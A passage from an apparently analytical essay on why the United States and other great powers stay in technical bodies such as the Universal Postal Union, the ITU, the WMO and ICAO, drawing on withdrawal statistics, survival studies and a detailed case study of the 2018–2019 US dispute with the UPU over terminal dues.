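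Other great powers have a similar record. Britain was outside UNESCO from the end of 1985 until 1997. It also left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and France left two years later. In 2018, after failing to overturn the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling, Japan announced that it would leave the commission. All three countries stayed in the UPU, the ITU, the WMO and ICAO. The contrast with these bodies is especially clear for the whaling commission, because it restricts something Japan wanted to do, and leaving freed Japan from the restriction at once.

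### The American review and the list of January 2026

The second Trump administration made many more choices about which bodies to leave and which to keep. On 4 February 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14199, which gave the Secretary of State six months to review every intergovernmental organisation that the United States belonged to and supported, and every treaty to which it was a party. Schaefer notes that the review covered nearly 200 organisations and missed its August deadline.

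On 7 January 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the United States to withdraw from 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), does not list the UPU, the ITU, the WMO or ICAO.

Technical work did not protect an organisation. Among the 35 are several small bodies with narrow, practical jobs:

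- the International Tropical Timber Organization, which promotes trade in timber from sustainably managed forests;
- the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which collects figures on the two metals;
- the International Centre for the Study of the Preservation and Restoration of Cultural Property, which trains conservators;
- the International Cotton Advisory Committee, which publishes statistics and forecasts for the cotton trade;
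- the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories.

An American zinc producer can read a market forecast whether or not the United States belongs to the study group that published it. The group's members don't have to provide anything to the United States or refrain from anything on its behalf. The body on the list that most resembles a network is an agreement on piracy in Asia, whose members share reports of attacks on ships.

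The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Jean Galbraith points out in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that most of the 66 entries are not organisations or treaties. Many are informal forums or offices inside the UN. The United States cannot leave the UN University, for example, because the university has no member states. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the country belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful are on the list.

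If the handful was ten and the White House had chosen the names at random, there would have been about a 62 percent chance that none of the four technical bodies was picked. The network explanation predicts their absence, but chance alone would usually produce it too.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) accuses many of the bodies on the list of promoting "radical climate policies", global governance and ideological programmes. Such complaints were not enough to make the US leave, because they also applied to two technical bodies it stayed in. The WMO works on climate and helped found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which is on the list. At ICAO's 2025 assembly, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accused the agency of wasting resources on social programmes and climate finance, as GreenAir News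 reported. He also called its work programme years out of date. But the administration tried to change ICAO from inside, by submitting a proposal to the assembly.

The UN's five regional economic commissions offer another comparison because their mandates are similar. Four are on the US withdrawal list. IISD (2026), an environmental research institute, notes that the United States remains in the fifth, the Economic Commission for Europe. That commission writes vehicle regulations and standards for electronic trade documents, which is similar to the technical bodies' work. Its region also includes North America, and the United States has more influence in it than in the African or West Asian commission.

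Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas favour influence as the explanation for the whole list. In their view, the administration left small bodies where it had little say and kept large ones such as the World Bank, where the United States holds the biggest voting share. Influence explains more of what the United States kept than network benefits do, because the World Bank runs no network. The two explanations are hard to separate at ICAO and the ITU, where the United States has both a lot of influence and large network benefits.

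### What has happened since

Galbraith describes the memorandum as an instruction to the State Department and other agencies, which must still notify each organisation. The day after the memorandum, the Treasury announced that the United States was leaving the Green Climate Fund. Withdrawal from the WHO, which Trump had ordered a year earlier, took effect the same month.

On 28 September 2026 the United States also notified the Council of Europe that it would leave the Group of States against Corruption, as ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reported. Only Russia and Belarus had left that group before. The administration was weighing further steps, and the January memorandum had described the president's review as still "ongoing". The United States has therefore stayed in the four technical bodies through two rounds of withdrawals, but it has not publicly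 promised to remain. The clearest sign of its commitment is at the ITU, where an American-sponsored candidate won a second term as Secretary-General in November 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

Christina Cottiero (2026), in *Five Questions on America's Withdrawal from International Organizations*, considers the present exits different in kind from earlier ones. When the United States left UNESCO in the 1980s, she says, it was trying to force reforms and still supported the wider system, whereas the current administration is hostile to international organisations as such. If she is right, its decision so far to stay in the four bodies, which it considered while looking for organisations to leave, deserves more weight than the same decision by a friendlier government would.

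### Staying without paying

The accounts of three of the four bodies show that the United States has treated them quite differently.

The US government does not appear among the member states in arrears on a list of debtors that the ITU compiled for its council (ITU, 2026). The list covers contributions up to 2024 that were still unpaid at 31 March 2026. It includes several American companies, as well as Russia, which owed about 1.26 million Swiss francs for 2022–2024.

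The United States paid ICAO 13.7 million Canadian dollars towards its 2025 assessment, according to ICAO's *Financial Statements and Reports of the External Auditor* (2026). China paid 17.3 million. At the end of the year, members still owed ICAO a total of 26 million.

The WMO has fared worst. Emma Farge of Reuters reported that members owed it about 48 million Swiss francs at the end of August 2025, two-thirds of its annual budget, and that the United States owed more than 30 million of this. The organisation planned to cut 26 posts. American delegates nevertheless took part in its congress that autumn. By 31 May 2026 members' total debt had risen to 77.8 million francs, according to WMO (2026). A month later the organisation had enough cash for just over two months' work, plus a reserve for another six weeks. According to the same report, an unnamed member with a large share of the debt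 had promised to make a payment soon.

For comparison, FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) shows that the United States owed 156 million dollars and 102 million euros at 31 August 2026. It had paid nothing towards that year's assessment. It had also left the WHO without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *US still owes WHO membership dues a year after withdrawal announcement* (2026).

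The administration let the WMO's bill mount up much as it did FAO's, so it was not simply paying the network bodies and withholding money from the rest. This supports the rival explanation that great powers stay because membership costs them almost nothing. The technical bodies do little to punish states that fall behind. Under ITU's *Arrears and Special Arrears Accounts* (2026), a company that misses its contribution faces suspension after six months and exclusion three months later, though the Secretary-General can negotiate, while a member state risks only its vote. A government that resents the expense of weather cooperation can stop paying and keep its seat, so it has little reason to give formal notice of withdrawal.

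### Did rivalry with China decide what the United States kept?

Matthew Lee and Amiri (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations* that, according to officials, the administration wanted to spend its money on gaining influence in standard-setting bodies where it competes with China, such as the ITU, the ILO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety rules for ships. On this view, the United States stayed in the ITU mainly to keep China from writing the rules, rather than to avoid losing a network.

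The ILO is the most informative of the three examples because it runs no network, so the United States can leave without any American service stopping, as it did in 1977. Schaefer sees two practical uses for membership, neither of which depends on a network. American negotiators can put ILO standards into trade agreements with countries that would resist American standards, and the organisation exposes labour abuses in China. He cites a 2026 ILO report that criticised China's treatment of Uyghurs more bluntly than UN bodies usually do. But the administration hasn't clearly chosen to stay in the ILO, which Schaefer described in June 2026 as in limbo, with no decision on membership or funding.

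The two explanations make different predictions about several organisations.

| Organisation | Does it run a network? | Rivalry with China in the American debate | American position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Yes | A reason to stay | Member |
| UPU, WMO, ICAO | Yes | Not among the officials' examples | Member |
| IMO | Partly, through common rules for ships | A reason to stay | Member |
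| ILO | No | A reason to stay | Member; under review in June |
| UNESCO | No | A reason to return in 2023 | Leaves on 31 December |
| WHO | Partly, through disease reporting | A complaint that China paid too little | Left in January |

The rivalry explanation does not fit UNESCO and the WHO well. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that the United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 partly so that China would not set standards in its absence. Two years later the United States gave notice again, although China was no less of a rival. Trump cited China as a reason to leave the WHO. Cottiero observes that China has expanded its staff in the UN system and argues more forcefully over UN budgets as the United States retreats. If fear of Chinese influence decided which bodies the United States stayed in, it should have stayed in both. Officials seem to cite rivalry when they already want to be in a body.

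The US withdrawal from the WHO also counts against the network explanation, since countries rely on one another for early warning of outbreaks. The United States may have expected to get those warnings anyway. A government that detects a dangerous virus has good reason to tell other governments, including those outside the WHO, and the United States can ask its allies directly.

The United States had belonged to the UPU for 97 years, and to the ITU for more than sixty, before the government in Beijing took China's seat in each. Competition with China therefore cannot explain why it stayed during those years. Competition with the Soviet Union might partly explain it, but a rival's presence can also give a state a reason to leave. American complaints about Soviet influence in the ILO helped push the United States out in 1977.

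The two explanations overlap at the ITU, because a coordination game with a disputed rule leads states to compete over that rule. Rivalry can then explain why the United States puts money and candidates into the ITU, while the network explains why influence there is worth competing for. Officials have said less about China in connection with the UPU, the WMO and ICAO. But they were giving examples, not a complete list, and silence about a body is poor evidence of what a government thinks of it.

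## Statistical studies: how rare withdrawal is, and whether technical bodies differ

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news reports and archives covering 534 international organisations and found 488 exits by states between 1914 and 2022. About a fifth were suspensions, and the other 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year. The yearly number has not risen recently, although there are now more organisations to leave.

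According to one account, a state usually withdraws as a last attempt to change an organisation after failing to do so from inside. The states most likely to try this are those whose preferences have moved away from the other members' and those that are losing power and expect to bargain from a weaker position later. Governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave, and about half of the states that do leave come back. A count of completed exits therefore misses most of the disputes in which a state used its membership as a bargaining tool, including the American dispute at the UPU.

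The evidence on preferences is stronger than the evidence on power. In *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) analysed an earlier version of the same data, covering 493 organisations and 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. They measured preferences by votes in the UN General Assembly. States that voted differently from an organisation's average member were more likely to leave it, but changes in a state's military capabilities had no significant effect.

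Neither finding explains why the United States left UNESCO and stayed in the ITU. The two bodies have nearly the same members, so on this measure the United States is about equally far from the average in both. Its power relative to other countries is also the same in both. Something about the organisations themselves must account for the difference.

### How many exits chance alone would predict

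To judge whether one exit in roughly 3,000 years of great-power membership is unusual, we need the ordinary rate of withdrawal per membership-year (one state belonging to one organisation for one year).

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild compare the 188 withdrawals with 162,127 membership-years, a rate of about 1 in 860. This rate is probably too high, because the withdrawals come from the whole dataset, while the membership-years include only those with data for every variable in their regression.

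A rough calculation from current memberships gives a lower rate. If the average country belongs to 45 formal organisations, half as many as the United States, the 193 members of the United Nations hold about 8,700 memberships in total. Three or four withdrawals a year would then be about one for every 2,500 memberships.

| Rate of withdrawal | Exits expected in 3,000 years | Chance of none | Chance of one at most |
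|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 860 | 3.5 | 3% | 14% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 1.2 | 30% | 66% |

The lower rate predicts almost exactly one exit, the number that occurred. The higher rate predicts more, but a shortfall that large would still occur by chance about one time in seven. The higher rate also describes the years after 1945, and many of the 3,000 years of membership are earlier. Between 1945 and 2014 the great powers had a combined total of about 1,830 years of membership in the four bodies, for which the higher rate predicts two exits. The only exit, the Republic of China's departure from ICAO, occurred in that period.

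*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) found that only 51 of 532 organisations had ever lost an economically powerful member, defined as a state in the top fifth of an organisation's members by national income or among its three largest economies. It is therefore normal for an organisation to have kept all its powerful members, whether or not it runs a network.

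The same two scholars acknowledged in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* interview that future exits may not follow historical patterns.

### What makes members more likely to leave

The most useful statistical test would compare withdrawals from technical bodies with withdrawals from others. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild come closest, but they sort organisations only into economic, political and security bodies, with no separate category for postal, radio and weather organisations. They found that a member's odds of leaving an economic body in a given year were about two and a half times its odds of leaving a security body. The odds for political bodies did not differ detectably from those for security bodies.

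Size matters much more. They estimate that a member's odds of leaving a 190-state organisation are about one-seventh of its odds of leaving an otherwise similar 20-state organisation. The network explanation predicts something like this. But the estimate covers organisations of every kind, and large bodies may keep their members for other reasons, such as prestige or the chance to meet many governments at once. The United States has also left both UNESCO and the WHO, which are as large as the ITU.

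They also found that states are more than twice as likely to leave an organisation that takes binding decisions by majority vote. This supports the suggestion that great powers stay in technical bodies because membership requires little of them, since a body that lets members decline its rules should lose fewer of them than one that can overrule them. However, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal, so the support is weak.

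The largest effect in the regression comes from other states' departures. When the biggest economy in an organisation left, the remaining members' odds of leaving in the following year were about twenty times higher. Network effects could produce this pattern, but it also appears in bodies that run no network, such as the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which eight countries left within five years of Britain's exit in 2012. They may have followed Britain's example or just shared its complaints.

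### The American record in UN agencies

Comparing UN agencies removes some of these differences, because most have a similar, nearly universal membership. The United States has belonged to fourteen UN specialised agencies, counting the World Bank's institutions as one. It has left UNIDO (in 1996), the ILO and the WHO once each, and UNESCO twice.

| Agencies | Years of US membership since 1945 | Completed withdrawals |
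|---|---|---|
| UPU, ITU, WMO and ICAO | About 320 | 0 |
| The ten others | About 640 | 5 |

The United States has left the ten other agencies about once per 130 membership-years, far above the worldwide rate. At that rate it would have left the four technical bodies two or three times. This is better evidence for the network explanation than the worldwide figures, but it still isn't strong. The other ten agencies account for two-thirds of US membership-years, so if the five withdrawals had fallen at random, there would be a 13 percent chance, or (2/3)^5, that none would be from a technical body.

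Counting agencies instead of years makes the result weaker. The United States has never left the IMF, the World Bank, FAO or three of the smaller agencies either. It has left four of the fourteen agencies, and a random choice of four would include none of the technical bodies 21 percent of the time.

Adding Britain, which left UNESCO and UNIDO, and France, which left UNIDO, brings the total to eight withdrawals. None was from a technical body, and the chance of that falls to about 4 percent. But six of the eight were from UNESCO or UNIDO, and the calculation treats the withdrawals as independent. France left UNIDO soon after Britain did, possibly over the same complaints. The pattern may reflect problems at UNESCO and UNIDO more than anything that keeps states in the other agencies.

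Other research measures what states lose when they leave. *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), the book von Borzyskowski and Vabulas wrote from their data, tests this on economic organisations, which make up more than half of the total. States that left suffered limited material consequences on average. But states are more likely to leave if they expect small losses or have found a substitute, so this result is weak evidence against lock-in and does not show what the United States would lose by leaving the UPU.

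### Technical organisations live longer

A second group of studies measures how long the organisations themselves last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Of these, 218 (39 percent) no longer existed by 2015, having lasted 23 years on average. Members had dissolved 58 and let 48 lapse through inactivity. Successors had replaced another 61, and most of the rest had merged with another body.

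She compared types of organisation by their hazard rate, the risk that a surviving organisation will end within a short period, such as a year. Her model has a coefficient for each type that compares it with economic organisations. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of that coefficient gives the ratio of the type's hazard rate to that of economic organisations.

- For technical and scientific bodies the coefficient is −0.507 when every kind of ending counts as a death. The ratio is 0.60, so their hazard is about 40 percent below that of economic bodies.
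- When replacements and mergers don't count as deaths, the coefficient is −0.754 and the ratio is 0.47, a hazard about 53 percent lower.

If an economic organisation has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, it has a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty years. A technical body whose annual risk is 40 percent lower has a 55 percent chance, which is a moderate advantage. Technical bodies that do end are also more likely than other types to be merged or replaced, so governments often continue the work under another name.

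Eilstrup-Sangiovanni names the UPU and the ITU among the long-lived technical organisations, so both belong to the group with the lower hazard. But that group is defined by technical support and research, and it includes bodies that do not coordinate networks. Her economic category includes transport, so it could easily contain an aviation body. Her comparison therefore only roughly matches one between network bodies and other organisations.

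The number of members is a further complication. In her model, each additional ten members are associated with a roughly 27 percent lower hazard of an organisation ending. The UPU and the ITU are among the largest organisations in the world, so their size might protect them more than their technical work does. But she counted members at the end of an organisation's life, or in 2015 if it was still running. Old organisations have had longer to recruit, and successful ones attract members, so, as she warns, size may be as much a result of survival as a cause of it.

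Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, point instead to the size of the secretariat, the only factor that significantly predicted whether an organisation died in their sample of 150. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were less likely to die, perhaps because officials find compromises between members or defend their own jobs. All four technical bodies have well over 50 permanent staff.

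The way Debre and Dijkstra measured staff size weakens this result. They classed an organisation as small if they found no staff figure and no sign of a large staff in the literature on it, and obscure organisations that died early are the most likely to have left no figures. They also took staff numbers from the last year available. However, they checked older yearbooks and found that very few organisations had moved between the two size groups, which makes it less likely that shrinking staffs explain the result.

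### Do organisations survive a great power's exit?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) connect the two kinds of study by testing whether withdrawals cause organisations to cease to exist. They used the same survival method and most of the same control variables as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, and again found a hazard for technical bodies about 53 percent below that of economic ones. The agreement suggests that the calculation is sound, but the two studies share so many organisations that it is hardly independent confirmation.

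Withdrawals in general made no detectable difference to an organisation's survival, even when several members left in the same year. Only 13 percent of withdrawals were from organisations that eventually died, and only 7 percent of deaths followed a withdrawal. The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011. None died, and it later rejoined six.

By contrast, the departure of a founding member raised the hazard about fivefold. This may be because founders leave organisations that are already failing. For example, the United States and Brazil declined to join a new tin agreement in 1982, when demand for tin was falling. By 1985 the International Tin Council could no longer hold up the price, and it closed in 1990. It might well have closed even if both countries had stayed.

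The departure of an economically powerful state seemed to help organisations survive. The article suggests that the shock led to reforms or drew the remaining members together. The estimated coefficient of about −37 is hard to take literally, because it would make an organisation's death practically impossible. Survival models tend to produce such figures when one group has no deaths. Here, probably no organisation died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit, although five of the 51 that lost such a member eventually died.

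Most great powers that might leave the UPU or the ITU are both founders and large economies, so these two findings conflict in their case. But most organisations survive the loss of a member, so a great power that threatens to leave cannot count on the other members believing that the organisation will collapse. Its bargaining power has to come from what they would lose in traffic, money or cooperation.

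### What the First World War did

The First World War is a useful test because it affected every organisation at once. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 47 intergovernmental organisations just before the war and treated those that ended by 1929 as casualties.

| Type of organisation | Number in 1914 | Ended by 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 19 | 2 |
| Social | 12 | 4 |
| Economic | 10 | 6 |
| Security | 2 | 2 |
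| Judicial | 2 | 1 |
| General purpose | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are small, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If the sixteen deaths had been spread at random among the 47 organisations, the chance of two or fewer among the technical bodies would have been only about 1 in 200.

Technical bodies may have survived more often partly because many of them were large and worldwide. Nine of the 12 European regional organisations ended, compared with four of the 25 with global membership. The organisations that survived had an average of 14 members, compared with seven for those that ended. One technical body that ended, a secretariat founded in 1902 to standardise drug names, had only nine members and was barely established when the war cut off its travel and funding.

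An organisation can also survive a large change in its membership. The commission that managed shipping on the lower Danube survived the war, but the peace settlement removed Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey from it. A study of survival counts it as a success, even though it lost several of the most powerful states in Europe. These survival figures are therefore limited evidence of whether great powers stay.

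### Low stakes as a rival explanation

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni writes that the UPU, the ITU and similar bodies that survived had great practical value but "limited geopolitical consequences". Great powers may have stayed simply because these bodies dealt with nothing they would fight over.

One of her cases, a conference founded in 1882, supports this. It set common technical rules so that railway wagons could cross borders in continental Europe, and it served a network as plainly as the postal union did. But armies moved by rail, and France and Germany struggled for control of the conference. It was practically deadlocked after 1914 and dissolved in 1938. Network benefits did not keep it working once railways became important in war.

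The Danube commission and a similar one for the Rhine, however, survived the war, although both rivers mattered greatly to the powers around them. The commissions ran their own vessels and kept the channels open, services that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni considers hard to replace. The victors did rearrange the commissions' membership.

Low stakes also make it easy to leave, as with the small commodity bodies on the American list of January 2026. A government with little at stake in an organisation still needs some reason to keep sending delegates and, at least sometimes, paying its dues. That reason could be the organisation's practical value, and one source of such value is a network.

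Low stakes may therefore give governments few reasons to leave the postal and weather bodies, while network benefits give them a reason to stay. When a technical subject becomes strategically important, as railways did in 1914 and as advanced AI already has, the stakes are no longer low, even if the network benefits remain.

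## Case study: the United States' notice to leave the Universal Postal Union, 2018–2019

On 17 October 2018 the United States gave the UPU one year's notice that it would leave. The dispute was over how much other countries' postal services, above all China's, paid the United States Postal Service (USPS) to deliver small packets. In September 2019 the other members agreed to let USPS set its own price. The United States cancelled its notice the following month, two days before it would have taken effect.

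### How postal services pay one another

When somebody in Italy posts a packet to Argentina, the Italian post sets the price and keeps the money, but it must pay the Argentine post to sort and deliver the packet. These payments between postal services are called terminal dues. They apply to letters and to packets of up to two kilograms, while parcels have separate rates.

For its first 95 years the union had no such payments. Its founders assumed that each letter would bring a reply, so the work would roughly balance. *Terminal Dues*, the UPU's own history of the system (Schoorl, Linhares and Somasundram, 2021), describes how countries that received far more mail than they sent kept asking for compensation. Members agreed to it at their 1969 congress in Tokyo, and the payments began in 1971.

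The members normally revise the rates at a congress every four years. They divide themselves into groups, mostly by national income, and the poorer groups have paid less. In 2018 the United States was in group I, and China was in group III with Brazil, Mexico and Russia.

Online shopping then brought more goods into the letter post. *International Mail* (2017), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the volume of mail reaching USPS under terminal dues rose 86 percent between fiscal years 2012 and 2016. Most of it was packets, which cost more to handle than letters, but the union had no separate rate for them. At their 2016 congress in Istanbul, members agreed on a higher rate for packets. It took effect in January 2018 and was due to rise 13 percent a year for China's group.

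### One packet from China to the United States

Suppose a seller in Shenzhen posts a 100-gram phone case to a buyer in Ohio. The table shows what China Post owed USPS under the public rates for delivering it, and what it would have owed if the 2016 schedule had stayed in force.

| Date | Public rate | 2016 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.91 | $0.91 |
| 2019 | $1.03 | $1.03 |
| From July 2020 | $3.32 | $1.16 |
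| From January 2021 | $3.68 | $1.32 |

The *Simple Terminal Dues Calculator* (2016), a spreadsheet based on the proposal that went to the Istanbul congress, gives the scheduled amounts. PARCEL's *2021 International Mail Changes and Mailer Uncertainty* gives the later public rates in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value depends on five major currencies. From July 2020, USPS charged 2.088 SDR per packet plus 2.878 SDR per kilogram. For a 100-gram packet, that is 2.088 + 0.288 = 2.376 SDR, or $3.32 at the calculator's exchange rate of about $1.397 per SDR.

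The charge therefore more than tripled. For a packet of 158 grams, the worldwide average, the same method gives a rise of about 212 percent, consistent with the increase of more than 210 percent that Schoorl and colleagues report.

Multichannel Merchant's *Cross-Border Shipping Costs Going Up July 1, More Hikes in January* put the new rate at about 70 percent of the American domestic rate, which implies that the old rate was perhaps a quarter of the domestic one. The comparison exaggerates the bargain, however. GAO pointed out that packets under terminal dues came without tracking and could take three weeks, and that 85 percent of domestic mail gets a discount because the sender has sorted it or done other work. China Post also had to collect the packets and fly them across the Pacific. Even so, the USPS inspector general found in a 2015 case study that five cheap items cost about $1.60 each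 to ship from China, while published domestic postage for the same items was $2.04 to $2.22.

China's place in a poorer group explains little of this gap. In 2019 Germany's postal operator would have owed $1.24 for the same packet, only 21 cents more than China's. The 2016 schedule would have put groups I, II and III on the same rate by 2021, but at $1.32. Chinese senders would have lost their advantage over German senders but kept most of their advantage over American ones. This is why the United States wanted to set its own rate and would not accept just an earlier end to the discounts.

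### What the old rates cost the United States

Peter Navarro, then the White House's director of trade and manufacturing policy, wrote that the system forced USPS to subsidise small packages, mainly from China, at a cost of around $500 million a year. Official figures are much lower. GAO reported that USPS lost $66 million on inbound terminal dues mail in fiscal year 2012 and $135 million in 2016. Post & Parcel's *USPS supports proposed terminal dues structure* cites losses of $74.8 million for 2014 and $97.9 million for 2015. Shortly after the notice, Dobush (2018) reported a government estimate of $170 million to $300 million a year in *Trump's Latest Salvo in His Trade War With China*.

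Navarro's figure may be a fair measure of the disadvantage to American sellers rather than of a loss to USPS. About 605 million letters and packets reached the United States from abroad in fiscal year 2016. Divided among those items, the recorded loss is about 22 cents each and Navarro's figure is about 83 cents. A gap of 83 cents is plausible if he compared terminal dues with what an American sender would have paid, rather than with what delivery cost USPS.

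Overall, USPS made money from terminal dues. It paid many foreign posts, especially in Europe, less than their delivery costs, and GAO found that its gains on outbound mail more than covered its inbound losses. American exporters and shoppers also benefited from the low rates. The USPS inspector general's *Terminal Dues in the Age of Ecommerce* named China Post and Chinese online retailers among the winners. The losers were express companies such as FedEx, which had no access to terminal dues, and American shops that competed with foreign sellers. Small shops suffered more than companies like Amazon, which could get volume discounts from USPS.

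### From the memorandum to the notice

Robert Taub, chairman of the Postal Regulatory Commission, which regulates USPS, said in the commission's *White House Announcement on Universal Postal Union* (2018) that the government had been concerned about the system since the Reagan administration and that little had changed.

On 23 August 2018 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Modernizing the Monetary Reimbursement Model for the Delivery of Goods* (Federal Register, 2018). In it he objected that foreign posts often did not pay the full cost of delivery, that private carriers could not compete with terminal dues, and that low rates encouraged people to ship goods from the countries that had them. It did not name China. Trump warned that the United States would consider "any appropriate actions" if the union did not respond promptly.

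The UPU's members met in Addis Ababa the next month and adopted a plan to overhaul all their payment systems. But under that plan they would not vote on new rates until 2020, and the rates would not take effect until January 2022. The State Department reported that progress was insufficient, and on 17 October the White House (2018) announced that the United States would give notice.

The administration said in its announcement that the State Department would try to negotiate new agreements, and that the administration was "prepared to rescind the notice of withdrawal" if the talks succeeded. The administration wanted to set its own rates by January 2020 at the latest. According to the Daily Maverick, officials who briefed reporters anonymously said the United States would prefer to stay in the union's system.

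The UPU's Council of Administration, which runs the union between congresses, decided the same month to speed up its work on rates. By April 2019 it had three proposals, which the UPU's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) sets out.

- **Option A** kept the 2016 method but brought the planned increases forward to 2020. The phone case would have cost about $1.32.
- **Option B** let every country declare its own rates for packets from 2020, up to a ceiling based on its domestic prices.
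- **Option C** also allowed countries to declare their own rates, but phased them in between 2021 and 2025.

In June enough members voted by post to call a special congress.

### The vote in Geneva

About 800 delegates from more than 130 countries met in Geneva on 24 September 2019. Navarro led an American delegation of 43. The rules required members to consider the most radical proposal first, so they began with Option B, which the United States preferred and China opposed. It lost in a secret ballot by 78 votes to 57, with 9 abstentions.

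CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019) records that delegates had expected a wider margin. One reason for the close result was a South African amendment that would have protected smaller postal services from very large increases. Navarro had already called Option C acceptable that day, but members had proposed many amendments to it, and nobody knew which version could win both a majority and American consent. The next morning the chair delayed the opening by two hours, then adjourned the session for another four while delegations negotiated.

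That afternoon the members approved a compromise called Option V by acclamation. Navarro told reporters that his team had "more than achieved the President's goal" (UPU, 2019). In a formal letter dated 10 October, the United States cancelled its notice and confirmed that it would remain a member (Parcel and Postal Technology International, 2019).

### The terms of the deal

Schoorl and colleagues describe the main terms.

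- **Early start.** A country that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post in 2018 could declare its own packet rates from 1 July 2020, without the limits on yearly increases that applied to others. Its partners could do the same for packets from that country.
- **Phase-in for everyone else.** Other countries could declare their own rates from January 2021, but their revenue from those rates could rise by no more than 15 percent in 2021 and 2022, 16 percent in 2023 and 2024, and 17 percent in 2025.
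- **A ceiling.** Declared rates could not bring in more than 70 percent of the equivalent domestic charges. Mailing Systems Technology's *The US Remains in the UPU but Changes Are Ahead in 2020* (2020) mentions an exception of up to 80 percent for a country whose costs are higher.
- **Protection for small flows.** The declared rates did not apply to the poorest group's mail to any country if it weighed less than 100 tonnes a year. For most other developing countries' mail the threshold was 25 tonnes.

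The phase-in limits compound to about 2.08 (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.16 × 1.16 × 1.17), so a country bound by them could roughly double its rates in five years. USPS tripled its rate for China in one step. The United States got its own rates six months later than it had demanded, but eighteen months before any rates would have changed under the union's normal timetable.

It also agreed to pay for the early start. According to PARCEL, the union would receive 8 million Swiss francs (about $8.8 million) a year for five years. Each annual payment was about a fifteenth of what USPS lost on inbound terminal dues mail in 2016. USPS said the outcome would let it support better customs data and security at foreign posts, both of which it wanted anyway.

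### What China gave up and what it kept

China's post office said its payments to other countries would rise by 27 percent in 2020 and by 164 percent in total by 2025, the AP reported. These figures match the phase-in almost exactly, since 1.27 × 2.08 is 2.64. They appear to describe China's payments to countries that followed the slower path. If so, they understate the increase on packets to the United States.

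In return, China kept the right of UPU members to have USPS deliver their mail, and it avoided immediate rate increases everywhere else. The official who announced the figures expected only a small effect, because China would also earn more for delivering foreign packets. China could also have declared its own rates. Thirty-one countries declared theirs in July, but PARCEL reported in late 2020 that China had not.

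The public rates may not be what China Post paid. USPS made separate agreements with many of the countries that exchange the most mail with the United States, and those rates are secret.

### What leaving would have involved

The administration planned to replace the union's rules with bilateral agreements. *Compromise ensures U.S. remains in the Universal Postal Union*, published by the National Association of Counties (NACo), noted that leaving would have required such agreements. USPS already had agreements with several foreign posts for services such as tracking, but these supplemented the union's system, which still supplied the common formats, the methods of counting mail and a default rate if talks failed.

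The Postal Regulatory Commission also approved a new rate structure before the Geneva congress, and Navarro said that the United States would declare its own rates "either inside or outside the UPU", according to Multichannel Merchant's *PRC Approves Lower Postal Rates Ahead of UPU Meeting*. The rates stayed under seal. Bloomberg Government's *New Postal Rates Help Level Global Commerce, Trump Official Says* reported that private carriers would have to negotiate their own terms with USPS. American companies that mailed goods abroad struggled to plan because they could not know which foreign posts would accept their packets after 17 October or at what price.

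Election officials similarly worried that ballots from abroad might arrive too late to count if postal services were still arguing about payment. Many Americans abroad vote by post, and several states were to hold elections on 5 November 2019, less than three weeks after the exit date.

The effect on shared codes and data is harder to judge. Postal services sort and track international mail with codes and barcodes that follow UPU standards. American machines could have kept printing and reading them, which supports the objection that an outsider can copy a standard. But customs data has to come from the country that sends the packet. A week after giving notice to the UPU, Trump signed a law requiring USPS to give customs officers the names and addresses of senders and recipients before most foreign goods arrived. Postal services exchange such data over the UPU's electronic network. Outside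 the union, the United States would have needed foreign postal services to keep supplying the data its own law required.

### Was the threat credible?

The administration would probably have left if the congress had adopted Option A. It had recently given notice to UNESCO and then left. It had prices ready and had told the public that it would impose them whatever the congress decided. The direct cost to USPS would also have been small. International mail makes up less than 1 percent of its volume and about 2 percent of its revenue, according to GAO's *International Mail* (2024).

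On the other hand, there is little public evidence that the United States had signed enough new agreements to keep its mail moving. A price list takes little work to prepare and would have been just as useful inside the union. Preparations that take substantial effort are better evidence than speeches, and by that standard the United States had only half prepared to carry out its threat. Other governments could also infer from the offer to rescind and the anonymous briefings that the administration hoped to stay. Since most threats to leave international organisations do not end in withdrawal, the other members had reason to suspect a bluff.

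Schoorl and colleagues write that an American departure "could simply not be countenanced", and their account suggests the union was much more worried than the White House. They worked for the UPU, which had an obvious interest in keeping its largest sender and receiver of mail, but the traffic figures support their account. In fiscal year 2016 the United States received 605 million letters and packets from abroad and sent 371 million, so foreign senders had more items at stake than American ones. A Chinese online seller who lost USPS delivery would have lost access to a huge market. The American exporters, mailers and voters who had the most to fear from a break did not decide whether to leave.

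### Why the rules changed within a year

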